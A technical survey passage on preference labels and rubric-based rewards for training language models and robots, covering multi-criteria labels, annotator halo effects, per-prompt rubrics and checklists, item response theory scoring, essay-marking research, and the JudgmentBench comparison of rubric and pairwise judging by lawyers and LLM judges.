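For the *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected separate choices for helpfulness and harmlessness, and single choices in which the annotator traded one off against the other. They trained three small models on each kind of label. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from.

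| Starting model | Helpfulness, single label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, single label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in every case. But the researchers used ordinary RLHF for the single labels and the constrained method from *Safe RLHF* for the separate ones, so the algorithm may account for some or all of the gain. The separate questions also seem easier to answer. Crowdworkers in Dai and colleagues' study agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, but only 61.7% when they had to give one verdict on both.

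### A matched test with robots

More recently, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) controlled for the number of labels, though with robot arms. Annotators watched pairs of robot videos and chose either the better attempt overall or a winner on each of several criteria, such as speed, smoothness and damage. The study compared robots trained on the separate labels with two groups trained on overall choices. One group used the same pairs, and the other used more pairs to match the number of labels, except for folding shorts, where a full match would have cost too much. The table shows success rates.

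| Task | Separate criteria | Overall choice, same pairs | Overall choice, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 64% | 77% |
| Put toast on a plate | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% |
| Average | 75% | 33% | 34% |

The researchers found that annotators produced labels 1.85 times as fast when they judged criteria separately, because they watched each pair of videos once and then gave several labels. Each pair still took longer to label. On the toast task, annotators gave about five labels per pair, which took roughly 2.7 times as long as making a single overall choice. But for the same number of labels, overall choices took nearly twice as much annotation time, and the robots trained on them did far worse.

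The toast task shows why overall choices can be hard. One attempt might use the gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while the other uses the spatula and drops the toast. Annotators have no obvious way to pick between them, but they can easily say which was cleaner and which was more careful.

Some of the advantage comes from which tasks were used. An overall choice can't record which bowl the user will want next time, so the cube task was bound to favour separate criteria. Without it, the averages are 73% and 39%. Each robot also had only 20 trials per task, and the shorts result was 11 successes against 6.

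The researchers also kept the criteria separate when training the robots. Each robot learned to act on a list of target levels, one per criterion, so its user could ask for a different balance without retraining it. In a simulated task, robots trained this way succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for robots trained on an equal number of overall choices, a difference within the margin of error. When the researchers averaged the separate rewards into one number, the success rate was 18%. That version also used a different training method, so the averaging may not have caused the low success rate. Still, the study can't show that separate labels would help as much in a language-model pipeline that adds them up.

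The evidence from language models is less favourable. In the study of code preferences described earlier, comparing responses on each criterion was barely more accurate than one holistic comparison. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a reward model trained on scores for five qualities did slightly worse than one trained on helpfulness alone.

### When one impression colours every criterion

Separate labels are useful only if judges assess each criterion separately. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for the tendency of a general impression to influence judgements of particular qualities.

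Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found signs that people's judgment of one criterion affects their judgment of others. They showed crowdworkers some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but no more likely to contain false statements or contradict themselves. The crowdworkers marked them down for relevance, but also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though they were instructed to judge each criterion separately.

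A halo effect reduces the value of each extra criterion. If a judge's errors on five criteria have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging the five scores removes only as much noise as averaging 1.2 independent scores.

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether tone affects judgements of accuracy. They told models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked errors in the responses. The researchers then checked 300 of the responses themselves, as experts. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

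| Tone | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three groups of responses in the opposite order to the experts. They found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, which contained the most. The expert figures are rough because they rest on about 60 responses per style, and the experts knew what they were testing for. But the gap between crowdworkers and experts is large in every row. A confident tone can therefore still bias a label when annotators answer a separate question about factual accuracy, at least if they have to look up the facts themselves.

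Overall scores have the same weakness. In this study they correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a response seemed, although good responses may seem more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how much different kinds of error lower an overall rating. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 responses, and another group rated the same responses from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt had much smaller effects. The researchers conclude that a single preference score underweights accuracy.

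People may still care about accuracy. The experiment on tone shows that crowdworkers miss most factual errors, and the errors they miss can't lower their ratings. The same problem affects any method that learns its weights from overall choices. If the people choosing overlook false statements, the regression will give accuracy a low weight, and a developer who wants accurate answers will have to set that weight by hand.

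The order of the questions matters too. Some crowdworkers gave an overall score after checking for a list of errors, and their scores matched the listed errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. Asking about criteria first is an easy way to make overall judgements more careful, but weights learned from those judgements then partly reflect the developer's own list.

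### Overlapping, badly weighted and missing criteria

Even with a perfect judge, a list of criteria can cause problems when some of them measure nearly the same thing. Ji and colleagues divided harm into 19 categories and found a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime. They describe a trade-off between having many categories and keeping them distinct. In an equally weighted sum, overlap counts a quality twice, so a list of correctness, accuracy and brevity would in effect give two-thirds of the weight to being right. Overlap also makes learned weights unstable, because the regression can't separate the effects of two similar criteria on people's preferences.

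Giving criteria equal weights doesn't guarantee them equal influence. If correctness scores typically vary by half a point and brevity scores by one and a half points, brevity will decide most comparisons.

Developers rarely have a principled way to choose the weights. Wu and colleagues searched a grid of values and chose weights with which all three rewards rose during training. This is a sensible test of whether the model can learn from the rewards, but not of whether the weights match what users want. Fixed weights are also the same for every prompt, although brevity matters more when a user asks for an arrival time than for an essay. Still, annotators who give a single holistic label also weigh the criteria, and nobody can inspect the weights they use.

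A missing criterion is more serious, because training can sacrifice any quality that isn't in the reward. Wu and colleagues tested this by removing one reward model at a time. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer as the model copied large parts of the source passages. The share of text that the relevance model accepted fell from 52% to 25%. Without the factuality reward, the model answered directly and made things up. A holistic judge might have penalised both faults without anyone listing them in advance, which is a good reason to collect an overall verdict alongside the separate ones.

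### Criteria that annotators write themselves

Annotators can also catch missing qualities if they name the criteria themselves. Torne and colleagues tried this on the toast task, where annotators used 41 different labels across 1,477 judgements. For the other three real-robot tasks, the researchers wrote the lists of criteria in advance, so most of the study's evidence concerns fixed criteria.

When people name criteria in their own words, one may write "speed" where another writes "efficient". A separate reward model for each phrase would have very little data to learn from. Torne and colleagues instead trained one reward model that takes both the name of the criterion and the video as input, so it can use what it learns from one label for others with similar wording. The robot still needed a fixed list, and for the toast task the researchers reduced the 41 labels to five criteria.

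Quality control is harder too. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, built a test set for reward models covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote criteria after reading each prompt, then used them to judge pairs of responses. Although the students had detailed guidelines and a background in computer science, the researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid and another 15% because the students' preferences conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs.

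## Rubrics and checklists written for each prompt

An expert or a language model can write a rubric for a single prompt, listing what the answer needs beyond qualities that matter for almost any prompt, such as correctness, brevity and politeness. For a question about treating a patient's acidosis, for example, the rubric could say that the answer should recommend a safe first dose and explain why the full dose is risky. A judge can then mark each criterion as met or not met. Researchers often call a rubric made up of yes-or-no questions a checklist.

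### From marks to a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for a fault. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, calculate the reward as

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here is a short rubric for the train question, with the marks for the four responses.

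| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the arrival time as 16:25 | +5 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Takes no more than two sentences | +2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Belittles the user | −3 | no | no | no | yes |
| Total | | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Reward (total / 7) | | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

Dividing by the sum of the positive weights puts short and long rubrics on the same scale, with a maximum reward of 1. A long, rude answer with the wrong time would score −3/7, or about −0.43.

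Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, avoid negative weights by rewarding a response for each fault it doesn't have. "Doesn't belittle the user" would be worth +3, and the rewards would be 1.00 for A, 0.80 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.70 for D. This raises C's reward a lot, but it makes no difference under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training algorithm that most of these studies use. GRPO generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. With either version of the rubric, the results are 1.39 for A, 0.28 for B, −0.28 for D and −1.39 for C. Training then makes A and B more likely, and C and D less likely.

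Negative weights are also easy to get wrong. One of Gunjal and colleagues' sample rubrics gives a weight of −1 to the criterion that an answer about solubility "must not incorrectly assume" something. Read literally, this penalises answers that avoid the mistake. They used only positive weights in their training runs.

### From totals to preference pairs

DPO trains on pairs, and the simplest way to make them is to mark the response with the higher total as chosen. The four train responses give six pairs, with gaps from one point (B over D) to five (A over C).

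Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, use stricter rules for a model that answers questions about images. The chosen response must get full credit on all essential criteria, though partial credit on one is allowed. The rejected response must fail an essential criterion or get only partial credit on two. Their total scores must also differ by a minimum margin. The researchers then keep the pairs with the largest gaps, up to four per prompt, and use no response more than twice.

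If the arrival time is the only essential criterion in the train rubric, C is the only response that can be rejected. With a minimum margin of three points, the rules leave two pairs, A over C and B over C. Training on these pairs teaches the model to get the time right but not to be polite, because D is in neither pair.

Yu and colleagues' model started with an average of 81.1 on three benchmarks. Training on pairs selected with rubrics raised this by 1.6 points to 82.7, while training on pairs selected by outcome alone lowered it by 5.3 points to 75.8.

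### HealthBench and training on medical rubrics

HealthBench uses prompt-specific rubrics to evaluate finished models. It contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, roughly ten per conversation, which an LLM judge uses to mark responses. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. The benchmark divides results into seven themes and five aspects of quality, so it can show where a model fails as well as its total score. The survey reports that leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower and they still handled emergencies unreliably.

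Gunjal and colleagues trained models with rubrics and tested them on HealthBench. They started from Qwen2.5-7B and about 20,000 medical prompts, had GPT-4o write a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the baseline, the same judge scored each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with rubrics improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms. A similar experiment with science prompts improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7%. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but is better evidence that the model improved, because HealthBench also scores responses against rubrics.

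In the best version in these experiments, the judge read the whole rubric, weighed the criteria itself, and gave the response one score from 1 to 10. Adding up criterion scores with fixed weights worked less well, and so did using the same generic list of criteria for every prompt.

In another experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

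| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the best row. The model's rubrics did as well as the physicians' when the model could see a reference answer. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about faults left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the fault criteria made no difference because a model writing a rubric can't easily predict another model's mistakes.

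### Checklists and research plans

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by showing the checklist writer responses of varying quality and asking it to list the ways they could fail. The researchers produced checklists for 130,000 real user instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses to each instruction, and a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family scored both responses on each checklist item from 0 to 100. A short program also checked items with exact requirements, such as a set number of commas. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained on them with DPO.

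They compared the result with training on labels from two reward models and on labels from the same 72-billion-parameter judge used without a checklist. The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows specific instructions, and the last two cover general requests. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
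|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |

Checklists were the only source of labels that didn't lower any of these scores. They helped most where users had set specific requirements, while Skywork, which was trained on comparisons, did better on general requests. The paper's title is therefore overstated. The comparison of the same judge with and without a checklist is more convincing, since adding the checklist improved every score by 3.6 to 8 points.

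Checklists also predicted preferences less accurately than both reward models on most of RewardBench. On its safety questions, checklists scored 71.4 and Skywork scored 93.0. This illustrates why Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

How the checklist is written also affects results. Training on checklists taken directly from the instruction, without sample responses, led to about the same score on InFoBench but a score 2.5 points lower on FollowBench.

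*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applied rubrics to research planning, a task with no answer key. A language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each of a set of published papers. Qwen3-30B then wrote plans, and a frozen copy of it with access to the rubric graded them. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words. Without a limit, plans grew much longer, because a longer plan tends to meet more criteria.

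Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave it an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. But they thought the original model's plans were clearer and more feasible, and preferred the trained model's on feasibility only 36% of the time. The experts also judged 84% of the criteria to be necessary for a good plan, so missing or badly judged criteria were probably more of a problem than bad ones. The grader gave the trained model rising marks for efficient use of money and effort, while a stronger judge's marks for efficiency fell.

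Agreement between LLM judges and experts was low. The majority verdict of three leading models had a kappa of 0.297 with the experts' consensus, below the customary minimum of 0.60. Goel and colleagues argue that such verdicts are noisy for single plans but informative on average. The experts preferred the trained model to the untrained one, which supports this argument, but the study did not compare the trained model with one trained on another kind of label.

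### Rubrics against comparisons on the same data

Viswanathan and colleagues' experiment is close to a fair test of rubrics against comparisons, because every method labelled responses to the same instructions, sampled in the same way. But each method kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most by its own measure, so the models were trained on different pairs. The checklist method also used far more compute, since a large model gave 25 scores for every item.

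In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two judges on the same source of 5,000 comparisons, taken from the LLM judgements in UltraFeedback. One judge learned to reason about two responses and pick the better one, and the other learned to do so with the help of a rubric. They then used each judge to select pairs for DPO. With a model from the Tülu 3 family, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 25.0% with rubrics and 19.0% without. With Qwen3-8B, it was 40.9% with rubrics and 38.2% without.

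Judging with a rubric took about 2.5 times as many tokens as judging without one. When Kawabata and Sugawara gave the judge without rubrics the same number of tokens, letting it vote over more attempts, the judge with rubrics still led by about 2 to 3 points on RewardBench. These token counts exclude preparing the training data, which required sampling and testing 16 rubrics for every comparison.

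*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that a judge with rubrics predicted 82.3% of preferences on a Chinese-language test, compared with 79.6% for the best open reward model that returns a single number. The judge needed no special training, but it had 235 billion parameters. None of these experiments holds both data and cost equal, so they can't show whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy rubrics or more comparisons.

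### What goes wrong in the sum

Many criteria don't help tell responses apart. If the train rubric gave 5 points for answering in English, all four responses would get them. C's reward would rise from 0.29 to 0.58, but GRPO would produce the same update. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group, though the judge still has to check every criterion.

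Prompt-specific criteria can overlap, as those in a fixed list can. Gunjal and colleagues' sample rubric for the acidosis question gives 8 of its 22 positive points for a single calculation (5 for applying the right formula and 3 for showing the steps), but only 5 for recommending the safe dose. *CDRRM* (2026) attributes such redundancy to methods that generate criteria too coarsely.

A penalty can also cancel an unrelated gain. If the penalty for belittling the user were 2 points instead of 3, D would tie with B at 5 points, because its brevity would offset its rudeness. GRPO would then treat the long response and the offensive one as equally good.

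Wrong verdicts matter most when the responses are nearly the same. Suppose eight responses are all correct, brief and polite, but the judge wrongly marks one as too long, so seven get 7 points and one gets 5. GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the small standard deviation, which gives the seven an advantage of 0.38 and the other −2.65. Training then pushes strongly against a good response.

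Even rare errors of this kind can matter. When Yazdani and colleagues repeated each judgement three times, 1.27% of verdicts differed from the majority. At that rate, eight responses with ten criteria each would contain about one stray verdict. This rate measures consistency, not accuracy. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, human judgements from an audit of 100 responses matched GPT-4o's verdicts on 90.9% of criteria, after weighting, and its preferences on 96.0% of pairs. Most disagreements concerned softer criteria such as completeness and clarity. Agreement was higher on pairs partly because some errors cancel out in the total, and partly because the researchers had designed some responses to be much better than others.

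A rubric total can be correct and still reward the wrong part of a response. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 solutions to maths problems. They found that 18.2% of the reasoning steps were wrong in solutions with the right answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with the wrong answer. A single reward for the whole solution encourages or discourages all its steps together. Xie and colleagues instead had the judge link each criterion to a step, compared that step's marks across solutions and applied the result only to the words in that step, while keeping a separate reward for the final answer. Compared with using one rubric total, this raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 3.57 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. Part of the benefit comes from locating faults,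 as in Wu and colleagues' work on marking errors.

### Treating a rubric as a test

Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each criterion as an exam question, with a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates good responses from bad ones. For a response of quality z,

P(response meets the criterion) = Φ(a · (z − b))

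where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. A response whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting it. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the marks, with a mild pull towards the average.

Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. One response fails only the hardest criterion and another fails only the easiest. An equally weighted sum would give both two points out of three. The item-response method gives the first a reward of 0.34 and the second 0.25, because failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of a poor response.

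A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the criterion's wording. It keeps learning from new verdicts while the language model trains, since criteria become easier as that model improves. The judge can also use these estimates to choose which criteria to check, starting with those whose difficulty is close to the responses' estimated quality. A very hard criterion reveals little about weak responses because nearly all of them will fail it.

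The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. On average, the starting model met 71.0% of the criteria. Training with the usual weighted sum raised this to 73.4%, and the item-response method raised it to 75.1%. Another method, which keeps the sum but gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ, reached 74.3%. When the judge checked only the most informative half of the criteria, the item-response method came within 0.1 points of the usual weighted sum with every criterion checked.

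The advantage didn't carry over to other models. The item-response method was 0.2 points behind the weighted sum on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points ahead on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had only one training run, so chance could explain differences this small and perhaps some of the larger gain. The main measure, the share of criteria met, doesn't show whether people would prefer the answers.

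When the researchers added errors to a subset of the criteria, the method's rewards stayed closer to the error-free rewards than a simple count did. The simple count did slightly better when errors affected all criteria evenly or when the judge was lenient towards long responses.

A more basic limit is the assumption that every criterion measures the same underlying quality, so that a better response is more likely to meet each of them. This is reasonable for a list of facts that a medical answer should contain, but it doesn't hold for the train rubric if fuller explanations are more helpful and less brief. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several qualities for rubrics with such trade-offs.

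### Rubrics derived from comparisons

Comparisons are much more widely available than expert rubrics, so researchers have looked for ways to derive rubrics from comparisons. In principle, a language model can read a chosen and a rejected response and write down what makes the chosen one better. But it has to guess the judge's reason, because the comparison only records which response the judge chose. If a judge picks A over C, the criterion could be "gives the arrival time as 16:25", "wishes the user a good journey" or "doesn't say 'sharp'", and only the first of these is useful.

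A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara tested judges on 300 difficult pairs in which the worse response had the more attractive style. A judge based on Qwen3-8B picked the better response 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. These figures probably overstate what a good rubric can do, because GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the chosen response from the rejected one.

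To solve this, the researchers have a model write 16 rubrics for each comparison and measure how much each one moves the judge towards or away from the response labelled as better. They use the most helpful and the most misleading rubric as a DPO pair to train the rubric writer. The judge learns from both to recognise and ignore misleading ones. When nine out of ten rubrics were bad, a Qwen judge trained this way was right about 70% of the time, compared with 52% for a judge that had not learned to reject them.

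*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also trains a rubric writer and a judge together, and rewards them when the judge's verdict matches the recorded preference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a rubric writer on preferences between long research reports. The rubric writer learned to include penalties without explicit instructions, and 78.1% of its criteria had positive weights.

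Comparisons can also fill gaps in an existing rubric. In one of Rezaei and colleagues' examples, a rubric gives 9 points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. Two answers get full marks, although one adds an irrelevant fact about acids. During training, their method compares eight pairs of responses to each prompt, with one response in each pair from the current model and the other from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over training on the original rubrics alone. The researchers also prove that, if the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, reducing the total weight of the missing criteria reduces the possible error in each training update.

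The weights can also come from comparisons. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) keeps every set of weights that agrees with a person's choices, not just one. If someone prefers a short, rude answer to a long, polite one, brevity must count for more than politeness. If the same person makes the opposite choice on another prompt, no fixed weights fit both choices. The procedure detects this conflict, which fitting a single set of weights could hide. But weights that fit a few choices may predict others badly, so developers have to check them on new comparisons.

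Developers can read and correct a rubric derived from comparisons, unlike a reward model trained on the same comparisons. But the rubric can inherit faults from those comparisons, such as the bias towards a confident tone that Hosking and colleagues found, whereas an expert who writes the criteria directly can require accuracy.

Comparisons do not make up for a weak rubric writer. Kawabata and Sugawara's weaker model, from the Tülu 3 family, averaged 58.3% on four preference tests with its own learned rubrics, up from 55.0% without any. An ordinary judge based on the same Tülu model reached 70.4% with rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model. For Qwen3-8B, which was a better judge to begin with, learned rubrics (78.5%) did as well as those from the larger model (78.4%).

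## Lawyers judging the same work by rubric and by comparison

Exam boards have long had to choose between rubrics and comparisons. In England, an examiner who marks a 16-year-old's English essay normally uses a detailed rubric that describes each level of performance. The alternative is comparative judgement, in which examiners repeatedly pick the better of two essays and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into marks.

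### Marking school essays

Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, notes that marking is little more than two centuries old and that universities adopted it mainly to cope with growing numbers of graduates. In his view, people who use exam results expect them to reflect the kind of overall judgement that came before marking. Comparisons also remove the effect of some examiners being stricter than others. Rubrics have the advantage of showing what a student gained marks for.

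The reliability of a set of marks is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between essays rather than from error. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners. Their method was adaptive, meaning that software used earlier results to choose which pairs of essays to compare next.

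That figure is probably too high. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) examined 150 English essays that examiners had compared in both adaptive and random pairs. Adaptive pairing had a reported reliability of 0.97 and random pairing 0.72, yet the adaptive marks were worse at predicting the students' other English results. With random pairs, good reliability requires many judgements. Across 49 comparative-judgement exercises, a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 took 26 to 37.

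A comparison takes less time than a rubric score, but each essay needs several comparisons for a reliable result. Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, found that a comparison took 94 seconds on average and a rubric score 119. Reliability passed 0.80 when each essay had about nine comparisons. Since each comparison counts for two essays, that comes to about seven minutes per essay, against two minutes for one rubric score.

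Benton and Gallacher also tested whether seeing two essays side by side improves judgement. Seventeen other examiners had marked all 150 essays with a rubric. The researchers replaced each real comparison with an artificial one, won by whichever essay a given examiner had marked higher. The artificial comparisons predicted the students' other results about as well as the real ones. Benton and Gallacher conclude that comparative judgement works because it collects many judgements per essay and combines them with a statistical model. Direct choices did have an advantage in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but those participants were crowdworkers rather than trained examiners.

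If the number of judgements is what matters, a faster rubric might do as well as comparison. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested a rubric in which examiners chose a level for each of two criteria but not an exact mark within that level. This took 3.1 minutes per essay, compared with 8.9 for the full rubric and 3.7 for each comparison. The last column of the table shows how well the marks correlated with the same students' marks on a similar essay.

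| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 1 | 149 | 0.61–0.73 | 0.60–0.64 |
| Simplified rubric | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Ranking in packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Comparisons | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Three examiners using the simplified rubric were as reliable as ten comparisons per essay and took about half the time. The reliability figures are only roughly comparable, because they come from different scales and the one for the full rubric comes from earlier research. Each method was also used on a different set of essays, and the differences in correlation between the simplified rubric, rankings and comparisons were not statistically significant. Still, this research gives no reason to expect comparisons to beat rubrics by a wide margin.

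### How JudgmentBench compared the two methods

In JudgmentBench, comparisons outperformed rubrics by a wide margin. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from a benchmark made by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. One task was to draft counterarguments to a brief, and another was to list the parts of a contract that a change of ownership would trigger. Harvey's experts had already written a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria.

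Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents at three levels of quality. Its prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance) and set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The researchers generated 50 versions at each level for every task.

The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the rest. For each task, a lawyer received three documents, one from each level, and either scored them all with the rubric or compared each pair, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated methods from task to task and never used both on the same task, so their rubric scores couldn't influence their comparisons. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

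The researchers then checked which method better recovered the intended order of quality, using two measures.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in the intended order, per judgement | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

For the first measure, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons, averaged the rubric scores, and correlated each resulting order with the intended order. For the second, they treated each lawyer's judgements separately. A rubric judgement counted as correct when the lawyer gave the better document the higher score, and a tie counted as half.

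### Why the two measures look so different

The same judgements produce a gap of 0.758 on one measure and 12.7 percentage points on the other, mainly because pooling removes random errors. About 17 lawyers used each method on each task. If lawyers err independently and each picks the better document 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will be right 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right only 64% of the time. The actual results are close to these figures, with pooled comparisons putting 91% of pairs in the intended order and pooled rubric scores 57%.

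Rank correlation makes the difference look even larger, because guessing scores 0 on that scale rather than 50%. Swapping two adjacent documents in a ranking of three lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

The 0.908 therefore depends on how many lawyers took part. Yang and colleagues note that enough judges with independent errors would reach a correlation near 1 even if each were right only 51% of the time. The pooled measure suits a benchmark with many judges per task. For a law firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts, the relevant figure is the much less impressive 66.9%.

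Adding judges doesn't help rubric scoring in the same way. Averaging removes the lawyers' individual errors, but the result approaches the average score that lawyers using the rubric would give the document. More lawyers won't correct for criteria that don't reward what makes the excellent version better.

### Why the rubrics did badly

Most criteria didn't separate the documents. When the researchers compared the points that documents from two levels received on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent documents got more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Total scores were spread over the whole range, so the rubrics weren't simply too easy.

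One possible reason is that the rubrics rewarded completeness more than the other five qualities in the prompt. The researchers checked 84 criteria from five rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities, but most of those concerned completeness. A rubric that gives points for mentioning particular phrases from a witness's testimony will give almost no credit for better judgement or more careful handling of ambiguity. Different rubrics might have done much better.

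Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the lawyers' better results with comparisons. Comparing may be easier than scoring, or experienced lawyers may recognise qualities that they can't list in advance. The study can't separate these explanations because the lawyers compared two documents holistically but scored one document at a time on separate criteria. Holistic scores from 1 to 10 for each document would have helped to tell the explanations apart, but the lawyers didn't give any.

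Benton and Gallacher's explanation doesn't fit here. Both methods had about the same number of judgements, and each lawyer scored all three documents for a task, so a strict lawyer would have lowered all three scores. The different result more likely comes from the kind of rubric. The examiners' rubric described general qualities of writing, whereas Harvey's listed points that a particular answer should contain.

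### Penalties and LLM judges

The researchers also gave the task to eight LLM judges, and all of them did better with comparisons. The table shows the share of pairs that five of these judges put in the intended order.

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
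| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

The two Claude models may have had an advantage because another Claude model wrote the documents, and all three may apply the same standard for "excellent" work.

When judging with rubrics, GPT-5.4 did worse than guessing because of the penalties. Harvey's rubrics deduct points for faults, and GPT-5.4 had to count every instance of each fault. These are its average points per document.

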